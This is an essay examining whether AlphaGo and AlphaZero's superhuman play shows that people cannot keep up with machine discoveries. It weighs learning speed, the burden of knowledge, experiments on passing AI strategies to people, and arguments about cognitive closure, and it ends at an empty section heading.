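# Do Superhuman Game-Playing Programs Show That Humans Cannot Catch Up? The Learning-Speed Argument and the Intelligence Explosion

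## How game-playing programs came to exceed people, and what is inferred from it

In self-play, a game-playing program plays against copies of itself, and a learning procedure adjusts it after each batch of games so that it wins more often. Between 2016 and 2018 DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, used self-play to build programs that play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. "Superhuman" means reliably stronger than the best people at a stated task, and implies nothing about other tasks. The later programs started from the rules alone. Within hours or days of training they rediscovered openings that people had worked out over centuries, and in Go they came to prefer sequences that no professional knew. Some people infer that machines learn too fast for people ever to catch up, that the same will happen in every field, and that a runaway growth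 of machine knowledge will follow. The strength of that inference depends largely on what the programs did.

### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They remove groups of opposing stones that they surround, and whoever controls the larger area at the end wins. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates that a typical game has about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. This gives a tree of possible games with roughly 10^360 nodes, more than 10^200 times the size of the tree for chess. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched vast numbers of continuations and scored the resulting positions with rules that experts had written by hand. Nobody could make this method work in Go. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that Go programs had stayed around strong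 amateur level for years and that experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away.

DeepMind's first program, AlphaGo, combined search with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable weights that a computer tunes on examples. One network, the policy network, gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. Dean reports that it then won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, and that more than a million games of self-play raised this to 85 per cent. DeepMind trained a second network, the value network, on a further 30 million self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched a limited number of moves ahead. The version of the policy network trained only by imitation suggested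 moves to consider, and the value network scored the positions they led to.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals of his generation, and won four. The most famous move of the match was the 37th of the second game, which AlphaGo played and Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee had thought of the program as a calculator of probabilities, but said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

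DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. As Dean points out, this is the probability that the imitation network, which was fitted to the habits of strong online players, assigned to that move in that position. It therefore measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand once somebody has seen it, and it does not show that a person could not have found it. In the fourth game, Lee himself played a move with the same estimated probability, move 78, and it won him the game, as Google reported after the match.

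### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo had begun by copying people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, never saw a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network f with weights θ. For any position s it outputs

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a score for the prospects of the player whose turn it is, with −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless.

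Before each move the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation is a walk down the tree of possible continuations. At every position along the way it takes the move a for which this sum is largest:

Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average score of the positions that earlier walks reached through that move. P is the probability the network assigns to the move, N is the number of walks that have taken it, the sum under the square root counts all the walks through the position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search therefore tries moves with a high probability early. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks, and Q decides whether the search keeps returning to it. When a walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network scores that position and the program updates Q for every move on the path.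 After the last walk, the program uses the visit counts to compute a new list of move probabilities, π.

Now π is usually a much better guide to play than p, because π contains look-ahead and p does not. The search takes the network's first guess and improves it. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and at the end the rules determine the winner, which gives each position in the game a result z: +1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost. Training then changes the weights θ so as to reduce the loss

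l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the win estimate, and reducing it moves v towards the game's actual result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities, π, and the network's, p, and it is smallest when p equals π. If the search gives a move a probability of 0.6 and the network gives it 0.1, that move adds −0.6 × ln 0.1, or about 1.38, to the loss. If training raises the network's probability to 0.6, the move adds only about 0.31. The third term penalises large weights, which keeps the network from fitting accidents of particular games, and the constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero) sets the strength of the penalty.

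The updated network guides the next round of searches. These are stronger than the last, so they provide stronger targets for the next round of training. As a safeguard, DeepMind let a new version of the network take over generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best version so far.

### Training times, games and match results

The AlphaGo Zero results come from two separate training runs, which journalists have sometimes confused. In the first, the program played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. DeepMind then trained a second instance from scratch, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days and 29 million games. This instance beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60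 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. *Towards 'singularity'*, a Business Standard editorial of the time, attributes the 4.9 million games to the 40-day run, which makes the program seem to have needed about a sixth as many games as it did. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) correctly reports about five million games in three days.

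AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, using one algorithm for all the games and training a separate network for each. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported a 100-game match at one minute per move against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. A year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, they reported a 1,000-game match at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that the training run for Go had also grown, from 21 million games in 34 hours to 140 million in 13 days, while the chess and shogi figures stayed the same. The table gives the later numbers for AlphaZero.

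| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | about 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | about 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | won 91.2% of games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion |
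| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The chess program overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which is the figure people tend to remember, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, all generating games at once.

Silver and colleagues tracked what AlphaGo Zero learned during its short training run. At three hours it captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. It discovered the standard corner sequences of professional play on its own, used them for a while, and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, simple chases across the board that human beginners meet in their first lessons. AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings on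 its own.

### The inference

DeepMind's own announcement supplied some of the language people used to interpret this result. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and that the program had accumulated thousands of years of that knowledge in days. They expressed the modest hope that similar methods might help with other structured problems, such as protein folding. A Business Standard editorial on the same result invoked the "singularity", which it defined as the point when computers surpass their creators in general intelligence, and closed by wondering whether such machines would supersede our species. Futurists more often use the term to mean a point beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs. After a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in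 November 2026, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that this might be the "Move 37" moment of mathematics.

Written out as an argument, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The machine found strategies that people had never found, in a game they had studied for thousands of years.
2. It found them because it learns faster than people do.
3. So people cannot catch up with it.
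4. The same holds in other fields.
5. So machine knowledge runs away from human knowledge, at a growing pace and without a limit that people could set.

Accounts of catastrophic risk from AI often assume that machines will become more capable than people and that people will be unable to catch up. If people could catch up, they would have some means of overseeing and correcting the machines. The argument above, if sound, supports the assumption by showing that such a gap follows from the way machines already learn. Otherwise, the assumption needs a different justification.

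Each later step in the argument needs an added premise to follow from the one before it. Nobody disputes that AlphaGo Zero found new strategies, but its advantage came from the amount of experience it could get. It learned quickly in calendar time, but McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that its three-day run contained about eight years of thinking time, because about a thousand processes ran in parallel. It learned slowly per game. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, less than 4 per cent of what AlphaGo Zero played in that run, and people become professionals after fewer games than that, with the help of teachers and books.

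The professional Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, offered a rival explanation. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, he attributes move 37 to the program's freedom from the theory and teaching that shape every human player. An experiment by Silver and colleagues fits his view fairly well. They trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. Move 37 itself fits his view less well, since the AlphaGo of 2016 had started out from human games. Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength also comes from the very large amount of computing it does on every move. After 40 days of training, the full program rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. The same trained network without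 any search rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

The inference from fast learning to "people cannot catch up" relies on an ambiguity, because catching up can mean at least three things. It can mean matching the machine's performance, which in Go would be winning a fair share of games against AlphaGo Zero. It can mean understanding what the machine found well enough to explain, for example, why a new corner sequence works and when it stops working. Or it can mean being able to check and use the result, as a player does who adopts the sequence because the program wins with it. People may manage one of these and fail at another. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as around 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Yates notes that the people responsible for Lean announced the next day that the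 proof had passed their checks. Nobody could have read it all in that time, so mathematicians could rely on the theorem well before they could have understood the proof.

This rests on a distinction between discovery difficulty, which is how hard it is for people to find a strategy or result unaided, and transmission difficulty, which is how hard it is for them to learn it once shown and to pass it on. If people played Go for centuries without finding a given move, that is evidence of high discovery difficulty, but it is hardly any evidence about transmission, because nobody had the move to show. Fan Hui, who thought no experienced human would have played move 37, also credited it with freeing human players to think differently about the game. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites one of the world's best players of the team video game Dota 2, who had lost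 to the program OpenAI Five. He said it did things no one had seen before, in a style "we pretty much just copy now". That is one player's remark, and copying a style is the third kind of catching up and perhaps not the second, but it is enough to show that a strategy can be hard to find without being hard to learn. How much Go and chess players have learned from the programs has to be measured. An opponent of the inference cannot assume that transmission is easy either, because some of what a program finds may depend on reading out more variations than any person can hold in mind.

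Even if people could not catch up in Go in any of these senses, extending the claim to other fields would need separate support. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to simulate the consequences of every move it considered and to score every finished game, so z in the loss function took almost no computation to obtain and was never wrong. Silver and colleagues themselves describe the approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Verifiable tasks outside games, such as formal proof, share part of this advantage because a fixed rule can check their results quickly and with little computation. Much other work is open-ended, meaning that no fixed rule scores the result or that feedback from the world is slow. Andrulis and colleagues do argue for the extension. They think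 experience with complex games, especially Dota 2, gives reason to expect superhuman strategies in real applications, though they concede that nothing guarantees one for any given problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did succeed in 2020 at protein folding, the example that both DeepMind and Business Standard had given in 2017. But Dean doubts that AlphaFold inherits anything conceptual from AlphaGo. If that doubt is correct, AlphaFold's success is evidence about AI in general rather than about self-play.

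Superhuman learning in many fields does not amount to a runaway either. The growth in AlphaGo Zero's skill was loosely a knowledge explosion, in which a learner's knowledge grows very fast while its design stays the same. Such growth can level off. Between the two AlphaZero papers, the number of self-play games in Go rose nearly sevenfold, while AlphaZero's share of wins against the three-day AlphaGo Zero rose from 60 to 61 per cent. (The comparison is only suggestive, since the match conditions changed and the number of training steps stayed at 700,000.) In what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which then design better ones again. AlphaGo Zero's training loop did not do this. It changed the network's weights but not the network's form, the search method or the loss function. It was people at DeepMind who dropped the human data, merged two networks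 into one, and later rewrote the program so that it could learn chess.

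## The case that machine knowledge moves beyond human reach

Professionals who analysed the first two games in Seoul thought that the play had favoured Lee Sedol and swung to AlphaGo only late on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, suggested during the match that they had misread the board (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). AlphaGo's training rewarded winning by any margin equally, so the program would give up points to make a half-point win more certain. People look for a lead in territory, and Yudkowsky thought Lee's chances may have been shrinking steadily on boards that still looked even to every human expert.

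He thought the professionals had seen AlphaGo's moves and still could not tell why they were strong, because they lacked the knowledge to work out what the moves would do. That is a claim about transmission. It goes further than saying that AlphaGo considers more moves than people have time for, which would be a case of discovery difficulty. His analogy is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house and has unlimited time to look through possible designs. This person finds the plans for an air conditioner and throws them away, because nobody then knew how pressure relates to heat.

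The analogy supports less than it seems to. A student today, with much the same brain as the 11th-century builder, can learn enough thermodynamics in a term to see why an air conditioner works. The builder could also run the machine, feel the cold air and decide to use it without understanding it. The builder lacked a teacher, as did the professionals in Seoul, who also had only a few hours. Yudkowsky himself added a warning to the post after AlphaGo lost the fourth game. He wrote that the loss partly invalidated his argument, and that machines might spend longer than he had thought in a stage where they are superhuman but have flaws a person can exploit. He still thought the argument held for chess, where programs had left that stage years before.

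In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Henry Kissinger (2018), a historian and former US secretary of state, wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. He feared that AI would find better solutions than people do but be unable to explain them in terms people could follow. He asked whether AlphaGo's new moves were "beyond the capacity of the human brain" or whether people could learn them now that a new master had demonstrated them, but he did not answer the question. He also pointed to the speed of AlphaZero, which in a few hours reached a level of chess that had taken people 1,500 years.

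Kissinger's 1,500 years are the time a whole culture took to develop modern chess, so they measure how hard the game was to discover. A gifted child can learn most of what was discovered in ten or fifteen years, because books and coaches pass on the results without the centuries of error. For judging whether humans can catch up, the better measure is how long the child takes, and whether that time grows or shrinks once the child can also study AlphaZero's games.

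The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari puts more weight on a difference in kind. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he reads "AI" as "alien intelligence" because it processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. He also compares ChatGPT to an amoeba, and thinks the step from amoeba to dinosaur, which took evolution billions of years, may take AI about twenty years. According to Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he now thinks AI may surpass people at invention within a few years, though a decade earlier he thought this might be hundreds of years away.

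Move 37 fits this picture well, since strong players would hardly ever have chosen it. But a program that thinks in an alien way can still reach familiar results. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, yet it arrived at the standard corner sequences of professional Go. How a program finds something does not by itself show whether a person can learn it.

### Speed, counted in games

Kissinger and Harari both rely on speed in their arguments, and we can test this with figures from Go. A professional who plays 1,000 games a year for 40 years plays 40,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days, which is about 120 such careers, or one roughly every 35 minutes.

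Cognitive scientists had made a similar comparison for the program that beat Lee. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), they estimated that Lee had played around 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo had learned from 100 million or more. They were impressed that Lee could compete at all. He won one of their five games against an opponent with about 2,000 times his experience. They also noted that a few games teach a person enough to beat someone who has just learned the rules. People learn far more per game, partly because teachers pass on what earlier players learned.

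A program that learned from nothing should therefore be compared with the whole community of players, past and present. In *‘As machines become more intelligent, they also become unpredictable’*, Hosanagar attributes to AlphaGo's team the claim that the program played more games against itself than humans have played since Go began. This is hard to believe. If only a million people play Go, a low guess for a game with professional leagues in China, Japan and South Korea, and together they finish two million games a week, they would match AlphaGo's 100 million games in a year and AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million in under three weeks.

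The part of the speed claim that survives concerns how well players keep and share what they learn. Most human games are remembered only by the two players, and those memories are lost when they die. AlphaGo Zero's training used games from about a thousand parallel processes to train one network. The network kept the effect of those games, though not the games themselves, and an engineer could copy the weights to another computer as easily as any other file. A thousand people playing at once would each learn separately and have to explain to one another what they had learned. The program also searches on every move. These are real advantages that the number of games per career doesn't measure.

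### A frontier that moves while people study

The argument so far assumes that a discovery stays fixed while people try to learn it. A stronger argument supposes that people can learn anything a machine finds, but that the machine keeps finding more, with each result building on the last. If the amount a student must learn to understand the latest result grows faster than the student can learn it, nobody catches up, even though no single step is too hard.

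The software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) made this argument in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. One consolation he expects mathematicians to turn to is that they will study what AI discovers. He thinks this will work for a while, but that eventually the distance from elementary mathematics to the frontier will exceed what anyone can learn in a lifetime, "no matter how narrow their focus".

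Some of Borretti's other predictions complicate this one. He expects AI systems to teach better than people do, which would help people reach the frontier sooner. He also expects firms that wait for a person to understand a result to lose to those that don't. If so, people may stop following the frontier because nobody pays them to, well before it becomes impossible. He states all of this as certain for simplicity, but in a closing note he makes it conditional on AI continuing to progress as it has for about six years, and grants that progress may be slower in fields where nobody can formalise the work.

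Economists have data on a milder form of the problem. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that inventors must learn what is already known before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer, or by specializing more narrowly and working in teams. Jones searched for evidence of this in records of 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found birth dates for about 56,000 of the inventors by looking up their names and postcodes on a public website.

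The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 over the period. The age at which people first patented rose by 0.66 years, or about eight months, per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch technical fields between one patent and the next, which Jones interprets as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation per decade. He also compared fields with one another. As a measure of how much knowledge lies beneath a patent, he counted the earlier patents that it cites, the patents that those cite, and so on back. Where this tree was larger, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less often. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 almost everywhere, from furniture to nuclear technology. Inventors in deeper fields had coped by narrowing what they learned. (The ages come from an unrepresentative group, mainly people who had not yet signed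 their patent rights over to an employer, though Jones found that adjusting for the differences he could observe changed little.)

*Against the burden of knowledge* criticises this work and offers a rival explanation, that academic institutions are decaying and that cautious funders and reviewers favour an ageing group of researchers and safe, laborious projects. That might explain the trends in universities, but Jones found larger teams and later first patents among every class of patent owner, including companies. The stronger objection is that new theories often replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Before Copernicus, astronomers could spend a lifetime on epicycles, the extra loops in Ptolemy's planetary orbits. Afterwards, nobody needed to study them to improve on the new theory. Jones acknowledges that simplifying revolutions of this kind, or faster teaching, could reduce the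 burden.

Machines may let knowledge advance faster than people can learn it. As long as people do all the research, the frontier cannot stay beyond students' reach for long, because those students will have to advance it. If too few of them reach it, research slows down. The inventors in Jones's data kept up partly because the frontier advanced only as fast as people like them could push it. AI systems that build on one another's results remove this limit, and I. J. Good's loop, in which the systems also improve themselves, would remove it more thoroughly.

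### When the frontier outruns the student

A small model shows how much the lifetime argument needs to assume. Suppose that a student who starts today would need D years to reach the frontier of one specialty if it stood still, and that new work adds v years of study to the path every year. After T years the student has covered T years' worth of material, and the path is D + vT long. The student arrives when the two are equal:

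T = D / (1 − v)

Let D be 8 years, and allow students 40 years of study, which is generous because it leaves them no time to work at the frontier. Later students start further from the frontier, so for each v there is a last starting date from which anyone can still reach it within 40 years.

| Years of study added per year (v) | Time to the frontier, starting now | Last start that allows arrival within 40 years |
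|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9 years | 280 years from now |
| 0.25 | 10.7 years | 88 years from now |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 24 years from now |
| 0.8 | 40 years | now |
| 1 or more | never | already past |

Any steady growth, however slow, defeats a fixed lifetime in the end unless something shortens the path. Better teaching can do that, and so can narrower specialisation, or compression, by which is meant new definitions and theorems that let a student grasp quickly what used to take weeks. Let m be the fraction of the original study time that remains after all such improvements. Then

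T = mD / (1 − mv)

and the student arrives within L years if m(D + vL) ≤ L.

Suppose that AI raises v to 2, so that each year of research adds two years of study. Without improvements, nobody reaches the frontier. For a student who starts now and has 40 years, m must be about 0.45 or less. Teaching 2.2 times as fast would be enough, and so would a specialty less than half as wide. Smaller changes can also combine. If teaching becomes 1.5 times as fast and better definitions cut the material by a third, m is 0.44 and the student reaches the frontier after 32 years. But a student who starts ten years later faces a path of 28 years, and with the same m would need 112 years. For that student m has to fall to 0.37, and for one who starts in fifty years, to 0.21. So m has to keep falling, and if the path grows exponentially, m has to shrink exponentially too.

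So the lifetime argument depends on v and m, and the best available figures come from a period when people did the research. In Jones's data, the age at first patent rose by only 0.066 years per year, after inventors had narrowed their fields. The pace at which AI proves theorems is a poor substitute for v, because results that branch off from existing knowledge widen a field without lengthening the path to any one point in it. People can also take much on trust. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and the critic of Jones observes that a software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without studying the engineering behind it. Similarly, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would lengthen the path only for people whose work depends on the details of the proof.

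Most of what a machine could deduce is not worth learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give a deliberately silly example, which starts with a few theorems and at each step joins every pair from the previous step with the word "and". Ten theorems become roughly 10^32 after five steps, all provable and none interesting. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that people will always have untouched directions to explore, because the space of possible mathematics is so vast and AI has limited computing power. Exploring those directions would give mathematicians something to do, but it would not help them follow what the machines had done elsewhere.

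### How far compression can go

Borretti's remark about narrow focus has force because specialisation has a hard limit. A student who specialises in a single theorem must still learn whatever that theorem depends on. If that would take longer than a lifetime, and the student will not accept parts of it on trust, only better teaching or compression can help.

Mathematicians have already compressed their subject enormously. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each entry in Mathlib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems in Lean, first as written and then with every reference to earlier entries expanded into primitive symbols. The written length stays about the same however many layers of definitions lie underneath, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry expands to about 10^104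 symbols. A person who read ten symbols a second, day and night for 40 years, would get through about 10^10. Mathematicians already work with things that nobody could read out in full, so great length does not prove that something is beyond people.

It is less clear that mathematics made by machines would compress as well. Aksenov and colleagues compare two simple models. In the first, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, as when counting strokes, and a few well-chosen names can shorten a string greatly. With names for ten, a hundred and so on, 999,999 strokes shrink to 54 signs, nine for each of the six decimal places. In the second, order does matter, and they prove that even a fairly large supply of names shortens the hardest strings by at most a constant factor. Mathlib resembles the first model, and they infer that human mathematics is a small, compressible part of everything that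 follows from the axioms.

People wrote Mathlib, however, and chose its contents, so its compressibility may partly reflect what people are able to think about. A program whose only criterion is that a proof checks need not stay in that part of mathematics. Outside it, better definitions might cut the work only by a fixed factor while the path kept growing, and m would stop falling. But AI systems also have limited memory and computation, and compact results are easier for them to build on, so they may also end up favouring mathematics that compresses.

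### Unable to learn, or unable to learn in time

Kissinger's question about the capacity of the human brain is different from Borretti's point about the length of a human life. If the brain cannot learn something, no amount of time or teaching will help, which is roughly what philosophers mean by cognitive closure. Harari's description of AI as alien suggests such a barrier but gives no example of one. Yudkowsky's air conditioner is, if anything, an example of the opposite, since people did learn thermodynamics. In Go, the best candidates for such a barrier are moves that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of variations. A person with enough years could check these one at a time, so part of the problem is still a lack of time, but they might finish with no better idea of why the move works.

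If people merely cannot learn something in time, the problem is that research moves faster than they learn, and people have some control over both speeds. AI tutors or longer careers would help students keep up, and so would slowing the research down. None of these measures would help anyone understand an idea that is beyond the capacity of any human mind.

Different evidence also bears on the two claims. One person who comes to understand a machine's discovery shows that people can learn that discovery. Any number of such cases would leave the lifetime argument intact, because it is compatible with every step being learnable. The argument would be weaker if AI did most of the research in a deep field for some years and new students still reached the frontier about as quickly as before. Go cannot provide that test because its rules are fixed and AlphaZero's progress seems to have been levelling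 off, so the frontier a student must reach has nearly stopped advancing.

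## The case that people can learn what machines discover

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings. A thief who tries one every two seconds may need five and a half hours to open it, but the owner can tell a friend the right setting in a sentence. People who expect humans to keep up with machines rely on discoveries like this one, which are hard to make but easy to pass on.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested whether people pick up such a discovery from a machine and keep it once the machine has gone (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2026). They paid 1,155 people to play an online puzzle. The player makes ten moves along the links of a network of 12 points, and each link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400. Players can reach the links worth 400 only by first taking at least three losses of 50. Someone who avoids losses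 can earn at most 2,000 (10 × 200), while someone who takes the three losses straight away can earn up to 2,650 (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). Players see only the links out of points they have visited, so they can't see the 400s at the start.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen consisted entirely of people. In the other fifteen, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, small neural networks that had learned the puzzle by trial and error. The machines trained on 1,000 practice networks in about five minutes, the time that people in the first generation spent on six. Players in later generations practised on two networks, then saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched that player's moves on four networks,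 repeated them, and tried each network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, as demonstrations for the next generation.

One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In all 15 mixed populations, somebody in the generation after the machines used it. Nine of these populations kept it to the end, when the machines had been gone for four generations. Since nobody met the same network twice, players had to learn a general strategy rather than memorise a route.

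A population counted as keeping the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so the figure of nine doesn't measure how well the typical player did. The mixed populations averaged about 405 more points per network than the human-only ones in the second generation and 229 more in the last. Their average was below 1,900 in both generations, so many of their members cannot have been using the strategy consistently. Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to describe their approach in writing. After learning from others, 40 per cent of players in the mixed populations described taking losses on purpose, compared with 2 per cent in the human-only ones. One player who had not learned the strategy wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

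### Why a discovery spreads or dies out

Brinkmann and colleagues then simulated 20 generations of 20 agents each, which let them vary how hard the strategy was to find and to pass on. In their model, an agent that makes k attempts finds the strategy with probability

1 − (1 − qd)^k

where q is the chance that an attempt tries the unpopular strategy at all, and d is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Human agents make 10 attempts each, with q at 0.01. Suppose that d is 1 in 1,000. A human agent then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the strategy, and the 400 agents of all 20 generations together have about 4 per cent. Five machines that make 1,000 attempts each with no bias (q = 0.5) have a 92 per cent chance between them. With the human bias they would have had 5 per cent, and with only ten attempts each 2.5 per cent. The machines needed both their speed and their freedom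 from human habits, the quality that Fan Hui saw in AlphaGo.

A strategy also has to survive being passed on. Take a simplified version of the model in which every learner picks the best of five possible teachers, as in the experiment, and succeeds in copying the strategy with probability λ. If a share x of one generation has it, the expected share in the next is

λ[1 − (1 − x)^5]

For small x this is roughly 5λx, so a rare strategy spreads when λ is above 0.2 and dies out when it is below. At λ = 0.5 the share settles at about 48 per cent. At λ = 0.3 it settles at about 20 per cent, which is one or two people in a generation of eight, so a little bad luck can wipe the strategy out. Such bad luck probably explains much of the loss in the six populations where the strategy disappeared. If learners choose teachers at random, the expected share is multiplied by λ every generation, so even at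 λ = 0.9 only 12 per cent of the original share is left after 20 generations.

In the full simulations, strategies that are hard to pass on also disappear, and they do so more readily if learners pay little attention to scores or the scores are noisy. In the experiment, 87 per cent of learners chose to learn from the highest scorer available. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can permanently change how people solve a problem if people rarely find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better.

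### How they found a learnable strategy

The experiment shows that discoveries of this kind exist, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers designed the task to produce one. They needed ten rounds of pilot studies. In the first, people could not repeat the winning strategy even after seeing it. In the next, with written instructions, 4 out of 10 managed it. When the researchers simplified the task, most people learned the strategy, but some now found it without help, which spoiled the comparison. Versions that required an exact number of large losses were too hard to learn in the time available. In the final design, a player only had to take a loss whenever one was on offer. The researchers also removed the roughly 9 per cent of networks on which this strategy did worse than avoiding losses. In a 2022 experiment by the same group, described on the Max Planck Institute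 for Human Development's *Sample Project* page, people copied a machine's better solutions, but later learners did not take them up.

The failures are evidence too, and in most of them learners did not pick up the strategy from their teachers. But people in these studies had very little time. The median participant in the main experiment finished in under 14 minutes, and could watch a teacher but not ask questions or read the teacher's notes. A chess student has years of study and coaches who explain. The pilots show that a strategy can be too complicated to pick up in a quarter of an hour, but they don't show that people couldn't learn it with more time and better teaching.

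The puzzle was small enough for a computer to search by brute force, and people missed the strategy mainly because they disliked losses. In the first generation this dislike grew over the six practice networks, so more practice of the same sort might not have helped. A demonstration is very effective at correcting this kind of bias, but it may help much less when someone cannot follow a long calculation.

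### Universal explainers and cognitive closure

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper, one step at a time. Deutsch thinks that people are also universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that anyone could. If a machine understood something that people did not, the difference would have to be in speed or memory, and people can add to both by using computers. In his view, to claim that part of the world would stay beyond our understanding, however much speed and memory we added, is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

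The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why people should be the first animals without such limits. His example of a human limit is the link between the brain and consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A rat, for example, can learn to run many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language quickly must also make other things hard or impossible to learn.

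The comparison with rats overlooks how people work around their limits. Unlike rats, people have invented notation, and they have used it to reason about thousand-dimensional spaces that none of them can picture. But Deutsch's step from computing to explaining is weaker than it looks. Someone can carry out a program by hand without knowing what it is for, so the universality of computers does not by itself make people universal explainers. His argument also needs the attractive but unproven conjecture that there is only one kind of explaining, which a mind has either completely or not at all.

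Even if Deutsch is right, his argument assumes enough time and memory, so it does not answer Borretti's lifetime argument. The smaller of AlphaGo Zero's networks needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to assess one position. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 400,000 years to work through the 1,600 simulations behind a single move, and would learn almost nothing about Go. Using a computer removes the delay, but the person may then be using the answer without understanding it. If sound, Deutsch's argument does rule out one thing Kissinger feared, a solution that people could not understand however long they studied it.

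### Perfect play without a summary

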